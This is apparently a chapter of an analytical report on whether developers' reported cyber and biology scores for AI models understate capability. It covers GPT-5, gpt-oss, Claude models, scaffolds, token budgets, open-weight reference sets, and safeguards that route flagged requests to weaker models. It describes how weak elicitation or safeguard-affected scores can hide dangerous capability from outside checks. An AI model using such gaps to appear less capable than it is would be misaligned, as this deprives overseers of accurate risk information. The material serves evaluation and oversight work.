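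## GPT-5's reported cyber results and what stronger testing found

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was about as good at hacking as its predecessor o3 and could not complete any of five cyber ranges without help. Eight days later XBOW, which sells an automated system for finding security flaws, reported that GPT-5 had roughly doubled that system's performance. Both reports may be accurate, because a hacking score depends heavily on the tools and time a model gets. A prediction from general capability would probably not have flagged OpenAI's report.

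### What OpenAI and Irregular found

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two kinds of cyber test. In the first, models attempted more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. GPT-5 did about as well as o3, which remained the best model on the professional-level challenges. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) later gave GPT-5's capture-the-flag score as 27%.

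The second kind of test used five cyber ranges, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-5 completed none unaided. When OpenAI gave it a rough plan of the attack, it occasionally completed two of the easier ones. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, did better, completing one range twice without hints. With hints, it became the first model to complete a harder range modelled on an online shop. OpenAI thought GPT-5 probably did worse because its runs were typically shorter. It concluded that the GPT-5 models were below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but warned that the capture-the-flag results were probably lower bounds.

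Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5 separately and allowed it 50 turns per challenge. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It did better than o3, but Irregular judged that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* adds that the model sometimes identified the right approach but didn't pursue it, because it doubted the approach would work or tried simpler ideas that led nowhere. A scaffold that made the model follow up promising leads might have turned some of those failures into successes.

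### What XBOW found

XBOW's system attacks websites and other online services to find flaws before criminals do. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes three things the system adds to a model: hacking tools redesigned for language models, a team of agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, and a coordinator that assigns tasks and keeps track of what the agents have learned.

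XBOW's pass rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79% when it switched from a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models to GPT-5. In a single run, the GPT-5 version found 70% of the flaws the older version had found, while the older version found only 23% of the flaws the GPT-5 version had found. XBOW also ran both versions against real targets from HackerOne, a service through which organisations invite hackers to test their systems. The GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

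XBOW has an obvious interest in showing that a model is more useful inside its product. Even if its figures are right, they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because XBOW looked for flaws in online services, while OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with the Sonnet and Gemini combination.

XBOW's headline figures compare two sets of models inside the same system. To measure what the system added, XBOW would also have had to run GPT-5 on the same benchmark with only a command line and standard tools. The results therefore suggest that GPT-5 was a bigger advance in hacking than OpenAI's tests showed, but we can't use them to work out how far those tests understated the model's ability. De Moor and Ziegler say they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment.

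The number of steps alone probably doesn't explain XBOW's result. Its agent needed a median of 17 iterations to produce a working exploit with GPT-5, compared with 24 before. De Moor and Ziegler noticed that in one iteration, GPT-5 could write long, correct sequences of commands that explored a target and acted on what they found. Earlier reasoning models sometimes spent many minutes reasoning before sending a single request to the website.

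Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, tested GPT-5 with a much simpler setup. They entered it in three live hacking competitions using only ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It finished 25th of 368 teams in the hardest competition. The challenges were new, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers. But people pasted in the challenges and passed back error messages, and GPT-5 solved only 10 challenges across the three events. These results show that it could solve some difficult problems, which is compatible with a score of 27% on OpenAI's tests.

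### Would a prediction have raised a flag?

Predicting GPT-5's score requires earlier models tested in the same way, and there were very few. OpenAI had replaced its capture-the-flag challenges in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, and the company reran only o3 and o4-mini as a baseline. An outsider who used older scores could have mistaken the harder test for a loss of ability. ChatGPT agent was also tested on the new set, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives no general index for it. That leaves two reference models, o3 (index 146.8) and o4-mini (144.9), for predicting the score of GPT-5 (150.0).

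A line fits any two points perfectly, so it leaves no residuals from which to estimate a prediction interval. Extending it to GPT-5 also magnifies any error in the two scores. GPT-5 is 3.24 index points above o3, which is 1.76 times the gap between o3 and o4-mini. If chance typically moves each model's score by 5 percentage points, the typical prediction error is

5 × √((1 + 1.76)² + 1.76² + 1) ≈ 17 points.

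The 95% interval would extend about 34 points on either side of the prediction, too wide to be of much use.

A larger reference set would probably not have produced a flag either. If o3 scored 30% and each index point adds 0.1 to the log-odds, as in the previous section's illustration, the predicted score for GPT-5 is 37%, 10 points above the 27% that OpenAI reported. The ECI's curves typically miss by about 10 points, so the interval would run from roughly 17% to 57%. Doubling the slope would raise the predicted score to 45%, and the reported score would still be inside the interval.

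The cyber ranges would have been even less informative. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, another OpenAI study from the same month, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges without hints. A score of 0% for GPT-5 therefore looked normal. Wallace and colleagues also warned that their basic tools might have understated the models' abilities. If so, the scores available for a prediction had the same weakness as GPT-5's score.

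GPT-5 mini's results were a more useful warning. Its general index was 144.2, almost 6 points below GPT-5's, yet it did better on the ranges under the same conditions. The unaided results alone could easily be due to chance. If GPT-5's true success rate had been 2 in 30, the same as mini's on the range mini completed, GPT-5 would have failed all 30 attempts about 13% of the time. But mini was also clearly better when both models had hints. An outsider could reasonably have asked OpenAI to rerun GPT-5 with a scaffold that made it keep working.

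### When every developer tests weakly

If every developer's testing misses a similar amount of ability, the trend itself is too low. The invented example below shows four reference models and a new model. Careful testing would give the scores in the second column, but every developer uses weak methods that lower the log-odds of success by 1, which gives the scores in the third.

| Model | General index | Score with careful testing | Score with weak testing |
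|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 23% | 10% |
| B | 144 | 35% | 17% |
| C | 148 | 50% | 27% |
| D | 152 | 65% | 40% |
| New model | 156 | 77% | 55% |

An outsider sees only the weak scores of models A to D. A line through their log-odds predicts 55% for the new model. The developer reports 55%, so the shortfall is zero, although the testing missed 22 percentage points of ability.

On the log-odds scale, subtracting the same amount from every score lowers the line without changing its slope, the scatter around it, or the correlation. A close fit therefore shows that developers' results are consistent with one another, but it is not evidence that anyone measured a model's full ability.

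The method can still catch a developer whose testing is much worse than the norm. If weak testing lowered the new model's score by another 1.5 on the log-odds scale, its developer would report 21% against a prediction of 55%. A developer that tested carefully would report 77% and appear to have an unusually dangerous model. This gives developers a reason not to test much better than their competitors, even if they don't coordinate.

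Developers' assurances may not reveal a shared weakness in testing, because a developer can honestly say that it knows of no better method when another company has one. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI told METR that it knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance. METR had asked about this for its evaluation of how well GPT-5 worked autonomously, so XBOW's hacking results don't contradict OpenAI's answer.

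### Longer runs and larger budgets

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had trained to use compaction to continue long tasks after its context window (the text it can consider at once) fills up. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI let the model use up to 10 context windows in its cyber tests. The model scored 76% on capture-the-flag challenges, compared with GPT-5's 27% in August, and completed four cyber ranges that GPT-5 had failed.

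General capability probably doesn't explain most of that gain. GPT-5.1, a related model released the same month, had an index of 150.3, almost the same as GPT-5's, and completed only one of those four ranges. Codex-Max has no index in Epoch AI's table, so an outsider couldn't predict its score directly. Codex-Max also had special training, so GPT-5 might not have scored 76% even with the same number of context windows.

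Irregular tested Codex-Max without making full use of compaction and found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse. Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. OpenAI's tests, by contrast, showed a large advance. The tasks differed, but compaction is probably an important part of the explanation.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular later studied longer runs directly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 can benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in testing. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, 20 times its limit for GPT-5 in August. Both older and newer models did better with higher limits, but the newer ones improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved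 only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds roughly 5 points.

A fixed budget can therefore lower newer models' scores more, as with the time horizons in the previous section. Suppose an older model gains 1 percentage point each time the token budget doubles, and a newer one gains 5. With 2 million tokens, they score 20% and 30%. With 50 million, they would score about 25% and 53%. The smaller budget lowers the older model's score by about 5 points and the newer one's by about 23.

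Whether this raises a flag depends on the reference set. If the set contains only older models, each of which lost about 5 points, the predicted score for the new model might be 48%. Its reported 30% could then be flagged, even though its developer used the same budget as everyone else. The flag would correctly identify weak testing but wrongly suggest that this developer was unusual. Once the set includes several newer models tested with the same small budget, predicted scores fall and the next score of this kind looks normal.

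AISI's finding concerns hacking, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not extend to all software tasks. AISI also couldn't precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, and its samples were too small to give exact success rates. GPT-5 came out three months before the models that gained most, so the finding doesn't show that a token limit lowered GPT-5's score in August. OpenAI's description of those tests gives no token or turn limit, so it is hard to tell whether one did.

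### What a report must disclose

A score is comparable with a prediction only if the new model and the reference models took nearly the same test under nearly the same conditions. For a hacking test, a report needs to give at least these details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini got different results on the same ranges |
| Version of the task set | OpenAI's new challenges in July 2025 lowered scores by roughly 30–50% |
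| Number of attempts and scoring rule | A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts would score 72% if one success in 12 is enough |
| Limits on tokens, turns, time and cost | Irregular allowed 50 turns in one study and 1,000 in another |
| Tools, scaffold and handling of long runs | Codex-Max improved greatly in OpenAI's tests with compaction, but not in Irregular's |
| Hints and human help | GPT-5 completed two ranges with hints and none without |

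Developers should also say how they counted refusals, for the reasons given in the section on biology tests. If a report omits several of these details, the first step is to ask for them, because any shortfall calculated without them could just reflect a difference in test conditions.

The most useful addition to the developer's report would be the score at several token budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer has not found the model's limit, whatever the trend predicts. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000, which a leading developer can easily afford.

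AISI and Irregular also suggest finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it is less suitable for estimating a model's full ability, because the success rate can keep rising after additional successes become more expensive.

Even after a model's score stops rising with more tokens, better tools might still raise it. To find out whether the whole trend is too low, outsiders need reference models that have been tested much more thoroughly than developers usually test their own. They could run those models with several strong scaffolds and, where the developer has released the weights, retrain them for the task.

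## gpt-oss and other open-weight models as a reference set

Open-weight models are the easiest to test thoroughly because anyone can download their parameters, run them for as long as they like and retrain them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists more open research and testing among the advantages of such models, and arbitrary modification among the risks. Thorough testing would rely on such modification to find out what the models can do.

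Outsiders could take a dozen open-weight models of varied ability, measure each one's general capability as released, and then raise its score on a dangerous capability test as far as their resources allow. A line fitted to these results, without data from any developer's report, would predict how a closed model, available only through its developer, should score after equal effort.

Almost any ordinary report might fall below a line fitted to open-weight models' scores under strong testing. To single out one developer, outsiders would need a second line, fitted to the same models' scores under ordinary testing. Suppose the ordinary line predicts 40% for a new closed model and the strong line predicts 55%. A reported score of 38% would then be normal for the industry but 17 points below what strong testing would probably find. Outsiders could learn only that the score was normal from developers'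 own reports.

### What further training did for gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shows what one point on the strong line involves. Before release, Wallace and colleagues made one version that no longer refused dangerous requests and others trained to do as well as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but couldn't build one this good from scratch.

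Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The table compares the biology version with human experts and a version of o3 that didn't refuse.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after further training | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the baseline | Lower |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below the baseline | 1 point higher |
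| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the baseline | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below the baseline | Lower |

The trained model did about as well as o3 on average on four outside tests run with SecureBio. OpenAI's model card, which covers the final release version, lists o3 first on the test of obscure practical knowledge, so gpt-oss's one-point lead in the table means little.

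Training hardly raised the model's hacking scores. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the score, but none added more than 4 points.

OpenAI attributes most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding web browsing. The released model scored 0% on the long-answer test because it always refused, so training could recover a lot of hidden ability. It never refused the hacking tests. Browsing didn't help on those tests either: the trained model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in that kind of work before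 the release, which left less for specialised training to add.

The gap between ordinary and strong testing therefore differs greatly from one test to another, so outsiders would need a separate pair of lines for each kind of test. They would also have to remove refusals first, or a model like the released gpt-oss would enter the biology reference set at 0% and lower the line.

Repeated attempts are another way to raise a score, and the study gives a formula for how fast it rises. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is modelled as

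1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

With α = 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same challenges. If p is 5%, for example, the 12-attempt score is 46% with α = 1 but 20% with α = 0.6. An outsider who assumes independence when converting a single-attempt score into a 12-attempt score will therefore predict too high a score, and may raise a false alarm. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

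### How far to trust that one point

Even this study gives only a lower bound on gpt-oss's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues used basic tools and limited training data, and they say that more elaborate scaffolds have helped in other research. Their work also predates OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which used much longer runs, so the hacking score for gpt-oss is best read as a result of mid-2025 methods. Outsiders can repeat the test when methods improve, because nobody can withdraw the weights.

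METR (2025) reviewed the study's method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI adopted 9. METR considered five of its six most urgent suggestions implemented. One suggestion concerned the test on published protocols. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. Every model in a reference set also needs to be rerun when a test is corrected, since correcting the test for the new model alone would create a false shortfall in its score.

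The sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI told METR that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but didn't share them. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High. The forum post *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* gives a roughly 25% chance that gpt-oss will in retrospect seem to have met the threshold, and 35% for o3. A reference set can help show whether a score is surprisingly low, but it can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't show how high a score has to be before the model is dangerous.

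The general capability index should also be measured at the same reasoning effort as the dangerous capability tests. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives separate results for low, medium and high effort. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition at low effort and 92.5% at high effort. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 67.1% at low effort and 80.1% at high effort. Wallace and colleagues used the highest setting for the dangerous capability tests. Pairing those results with a general index measured at low effort would make gpt-oss look unusually dangerous for its general ability and set the trend line too high for other models.

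### Equal preparation before the test

Scores scatter around any trend line partly because some models are better prepared for the test than others. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured how much of this scatter disappears when every model gets the same training for a benchmark before being tested on it. The study trained 61 open-weight models for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 model versions.

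Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. It also improved for the largest outliers. The average τ between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

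A single factor also explained more of the variation in scores after the training. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone.

The unexplained variance, which determines how precise predictions can be, fell from 30% to 14%. The width of a prediction interval scales with the square root of that variance, and √(0.14 / 0.30) ≈ 0.68. Relative to the spread of scores, intervals would shrink by about a third, so a margin of ±20 points would become about ±14. This is a rough estimate, because the component is calculated from the same scores it explains, and the training may change how widely scores are spread.

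If unequal preparation also accounts for much of the scatter in dangerous capability scores, equal elicitation should narrow those intervals too. The evidence so far comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests of subjects such as common sense, school mathematics and medicine, and none resembled a long attack on a network.

Zhang and colleagues also used only benchmarks on which this kind of training works. They required at least 1,000 training examples for each and dropped six where the training went wrong, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The Virology Capabilities Test has only 322 questions in total. With so little material to train on, the same procedure might help some models a lot and others not at all, in which case equal treatment wouldn't produce equal elicitation.

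Outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model. If they compared it with reference models that had received extra training, it would tend to look less capable than it is. The developer could do the same training itself or give an outside tester the access to do it. Otherwise, it is fairer to compare the closed model with the trend line for models without that training.

### Four to seven months behind

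The models that most need checking are more capable than any open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the best open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

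The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year, so a gap of 4 to 7 months corresponds to roughly 5 to 8 points. The gap in hacking is probably larger, because GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before the large jumps of April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

One drawback of an open-weight reference set is that the prediction interval, calculated with the formula from the first section, is wider for closed models whose capability index is above the set's range. In an invented example, twelve open-weight models have an average index of 140, a standard deviation of 5 and a typical prediction error of 6.6 percentage points. For a model with an index of 149, equal to the highest in the set, the 95% interval extends about 17 points either side of the prediction. For a closed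 model at 156, it extends about 21.

The formula also assumes that the line stays straight, which is a bigger problem than those four extra points. If scores rise by 2 points per index point up to 149 and by 3 points after that, the prediction for the closed model will be 7 points too low. Data from the twelve open-weight models can't reveal such a bend, so weak testing of the closed model could go unnoticed.

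It is also hard to find a test that suits both open-weight and closed models. A test that separates open-weight models well may be too easy for the best closed ones, and the whole reference set might score 0% on a test hard enough for GPT-6 Astra.

A later check, once an open-weight model has caught up, could still show whether a developer's past scores had been consistently low.

### Whether closed models follow the same line

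Closed models may have different strengths from open-weight models of similar general ability. AISI's results are slight evidence of this. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only Opus 4.5 on the long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the long attack. If open-weight models are generally worse at sustained work than closed models of similar short-task ability, a line fitted to open-weight models will underpredict closed models' scores on long attacks. AISI considers the evidence from its ranges weaker because it has few of them, and this comparison includes only two open-weight models.

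Differences in training data could have the same effect in either direction. For example, OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss. The scatter among open-weight models reflects differences between their developers, but it can't show whether open-weight models as a group differ from closed ones.

Outsiders can look for such a difference by plotting independently tested closed models on the same chart. If eight of them lie 6 points above the line on average, and individual models typically miss by 6.6 points, the standard error of that average is about 6.6 / √8 ≈ 2.3 points. The difference would then be fairly clear, and outsiders could add 6 points to later predictions. AISI and US government testers have examined both open and closed models, and SecureBio's dashboard could supply biology scores. But AISI made no special effort at elicitation, and says its set-up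 probably understates open-weight models slightly. Data like these can calibrate the ordinary line, but the strong line would need closed models tested as hard as the open ones.

Tuning to public benchmarks, which Epoch AI suspects is heavier among open-weight models, also shifts the trend line. In the earlier virology example, one index point corresponded to about 1.5 percentage points on the predicted score. If tuning had inflated every reference model's index by 3 points, the prediction for an untuned closed model would be about 4.5 percentage points too low, which would cause the check to miss anomalous reports rather than raise false alarms.

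A measure of general capability that is harder to tune for would help. Zhang and colleagues ranked models by how well they predicted the words of documents written after the models' release. For base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with their ranking on benchmarks after equal training, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-trained models, the average was only 0.51. Companies mostly sell instruction-trained models, so the measure would be of little use for the closed models that outsiders want to check.

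### Few families and high costs

Many open-weight models are also close relatives. Of the 61 models in the train-before-test study, 26 belong to the Qwen family. Models from one family tend to miss the line in the same direction, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated models. If N models come in families of m, and the misses within a family have a correlation of r, the effective number of models is about

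N / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Twenty models in four families of five, with a within-family correlation of 0.5, provide about as much information as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 7 independent models.

Having several models from the same family in the reference set also makes predictions look more accurate than they are. In the train-before-test results, the first component left 7% of the variance unexplained within the Qwen family but 14% across all the families. The 14% figure is the relevant one for a closed model from another developer, because that model belongs to a new family. Leaving out a whole family at a time gives a more realistic estimate of the error than the usual check of leaving out one model at a time, which keeps other models from the same family in the set.

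The cost of adding unrelated models depends on the kind of elicitation. One AISI run on a cyber range, with up to 100 million tokens, cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten runs of each would cost less than $500. Retraining at the scale Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker would cost at least $1 million per model, or at least $12 million for twelve. They didn't retrain the rival open-weight models in their own study, and say they therefore underestimated those models' worst-case abilities. Their study therefore includes only one strongly elicited open-weight model alongside several ordinary ones, which isn't enough to fit a trend line for strongly elicited models.

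A workable compromise would be to test every reference model with long runs and several good scaffolds, and to retrain only a few models from different families to show how much testing without retraining misses. Models retrained for biology would themselves be hazardous. OpenAI didn't release the versions it had retrained, and a public reference set should likewise include the scores but not the models.

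## Honest reasons for a low score, from filtered training data to safeguards

A model can score far below the predicted score even when its developer tested it carefully. For instance, the developer may have filtered hazardous texts out of the training data or used a different version of the test. The developer can usually support such an explanation with evidence, much of which outsiders can check.

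### Knowledge missing from the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without texts about hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they used another model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subjects of WMDP's biology questions. The strict filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, a looser version kept documents with these terms if a small classifier labelled them harmless, and so removed only 4.96%.

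The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored no better than chance when they rated each answer without seeing the others. In the usual multiple-choice format, filtering also lowered scores, but less than the best rival method did.

The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered about 50% of the public WMDP biology questions correctly. A filtered model that scored 25%, the chance level, would therefore be about 25 points below a prediction from its general scores. A prediction from training compute would be too high by the same amount, because the filtered and unfiltered models each used about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ parameters) × (550 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

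Their experiments also suggest ways to check whether a low score comes from filtering. They retrained the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, and the filtered models still resisted the retraining after 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, failed within several hundred steps or fewer. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. An outsider could therefore get some evidence about the cause of a low score by retraining the model on harmless text, which is much safer than using hazardous text.

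Another check is to put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking still did badly. If a model's score recovers when it can read the answer, that points to missing knowledge. A filtered model with web search may therefore be more dangerous than its score without search suggests.

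The developer could support its explanation by disclosing what it filtered, how much it removed and how it measured the effect. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering, but none gives these details. The developer could also train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and publish both scores. The difference might not be exactly the same for a much larger model, which may work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

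### Skills weakened on purpose

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's hacking ability relative to its other abilities. It did not say in the announcement how well this worked.

According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Opus 4.7 was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about equal at hacking. The commentary *Two Red Bars* cites Anthropic's launch chart, in which the score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, rose by 10.9 points while the score on CyberGym fell from 73.8% to 73.1%. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a fall of 0.7 points could easily be chance. The lack of improvement is more informative, since a model that gets much better at programming would normally get better at reproducing software flaws too.

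Another comparison shows no sign of weakening. Anthropic has published values of its own general index and ExploitBench results for three models. Opus 4.8 has an index of 155.5 and scored 5.45 out of 16 points, while Claude Mythos Preview has an index of 158.3 and scored 9.90. A line through those two results on the log-odds scale predicts 3.6 points for Opus 4.7, which has an index of 154.1 and scored 3.66.

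But two models are far too few for a reference set, and Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. If that lowered Opus 4.8's score, the line is too steep and predicts too low a score for Opus 4.7, which would hide any weakening of Opus 4.7.

A developer that says it deliberately weakened a model's hacking skills can provide strong evidence by comparing versions saved before and after the change, or by training one version without it. If hacking scores fell while programming scores did not, the explanation would be convincing. Outsiders could then test the released model to check that it is as weak as the one the developer tested. They could also ask for a short round of retraining to find out how easily a customer or thief could restore the skills.

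### One model with safeguards on and off

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, have the same parameters. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that screen for requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. It offers Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, only to a few vetted partners. When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

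The classifiers flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts on ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks and reported scores only for Mythos 5 with safeguards off.

When safeguards pass requests to a replacement model, the drop in score depends on how good that model is at the test. In Anthropic's test of exploiting flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable 5's general scores are close to Mythos 5's, so an outsider might predict a Firefox score near 88% and then find one near 9%, because Opus 4.8 is the replacement. On CyberGym, the same safeguards would lower the score by only about 6 points, because Opus 4.8 scores 78.1% there and Mythos 5 scores 83.8%.

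A score with safeguards on measures the model together with the classifiers and whatever responds when they intervene. It helps estimate what an ordinary customer could do, but it is a poor measure of what the model could do for someone who evades the classifiers, has an exemption or steals the parameters. Anthropic thinks that breaking the hacking safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible, and that a determined and well-resourced state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biology capabilities without safeguards.

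Safeguards can also distort the general capability score. On one programming benchmark charted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 4.8 took over whenever the classifiers stopped Opus 5 or Fable 5, which probably lowered their scores slightly. Including such scores in a general index would lower the predicted dangerous capability score, which could hide part of a real shortfall in the reported one.

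Most models have also been trained to refuse, so switching off the classifiers isn't always enough. Anthropic therefore ran its automated tests about known biological weapons on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, with this training removed. Anthropic expected that version, which came from an earlier stage of development, to have dangerous capabilities similar to the final model's, but did not compare the two directly. Running a few harmless biology tests on both would have provided some evidence of how similar they were.

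A developer should report the score with safeguards off and the number of attempts that ended in a refusal or a switch to another model. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported ExploitBench results both with and without safeguards. Outsiders can check part of this by rerunning some of the tasks and counting the blocks, because Anthropic's API returns a reason and a category when it blocks a request.

### Strong in general, weaker at one skill

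Developers don't train every model equally in every field, and the small second dimension in benchmark scores, "Claudiness", may partly reflect such choices. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model without specific training for hacking. On many general tests it matches or beats Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its hacking results are much less even:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5's lead in log-odds |
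|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: causing a memory error | 79.4% | 80.0% | 0.04 |
| CyScenarioBench: nine multi-stage attacks | 33.7% | 47.0% | 0.56 |
| Firefox: full exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 1.93 |
| The Last Ones: complete network attack | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | −0.98 |

In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, a model must find an unknown flaw in an open-source program and then try to exploit it. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, producing 4 complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13. Similarly, in the Firefox test, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, but Opus 5 turned far fewer of these into full exploits. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's tests of The Last Ones, but those tests used early versions of both models, and with ten attempts each, the lead could be chance.

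An outsider who based a prediction for Opus 5 on Mythos 5 would find a shortfall of 36 points on Firefox and almost none on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic had little reason to test carefully on one benchmark and badly on the other, and it used the same procedure for both models on each. A lack of training in exploitation is a more plausible explanation than uneven testing. It may also explain why Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model that Anthropic also did not optimise for hacking, completed only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges.

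To support such an explanation, a developer could disclose roughly how much of the model's specialised training covered each field, and publish scores on several related tests. Outsiders could look for harmless tests of the same skill, such as explaining why a program corrupts its own memory. If the model does badly on those too, it probably lacks the skill. In that case the low score is accurate, and the general index predicted it poorly.

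### Same name, different test

Tests often change while keeping the same name. Anthropic's CyScenarioBench figures for Opus 5 cover nine challenges, on which Mythos 5 scored 47.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 24.4%. In Epoch AI's collection, the same models scored 36.7% and 16.6%, respectively, probably because the sets of challenges differed. If the reference data came from the nine challenges, an accurate score on the other set would look 8 to 10 points too low.

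The opposite mistake can hide a shortfall. Opus 5 is 13 points behind Mythos 5 when both are scored on the same nine challenges, but its 33.7% looks close to the 36.7% that Epoch AI lists for Mythos 5.

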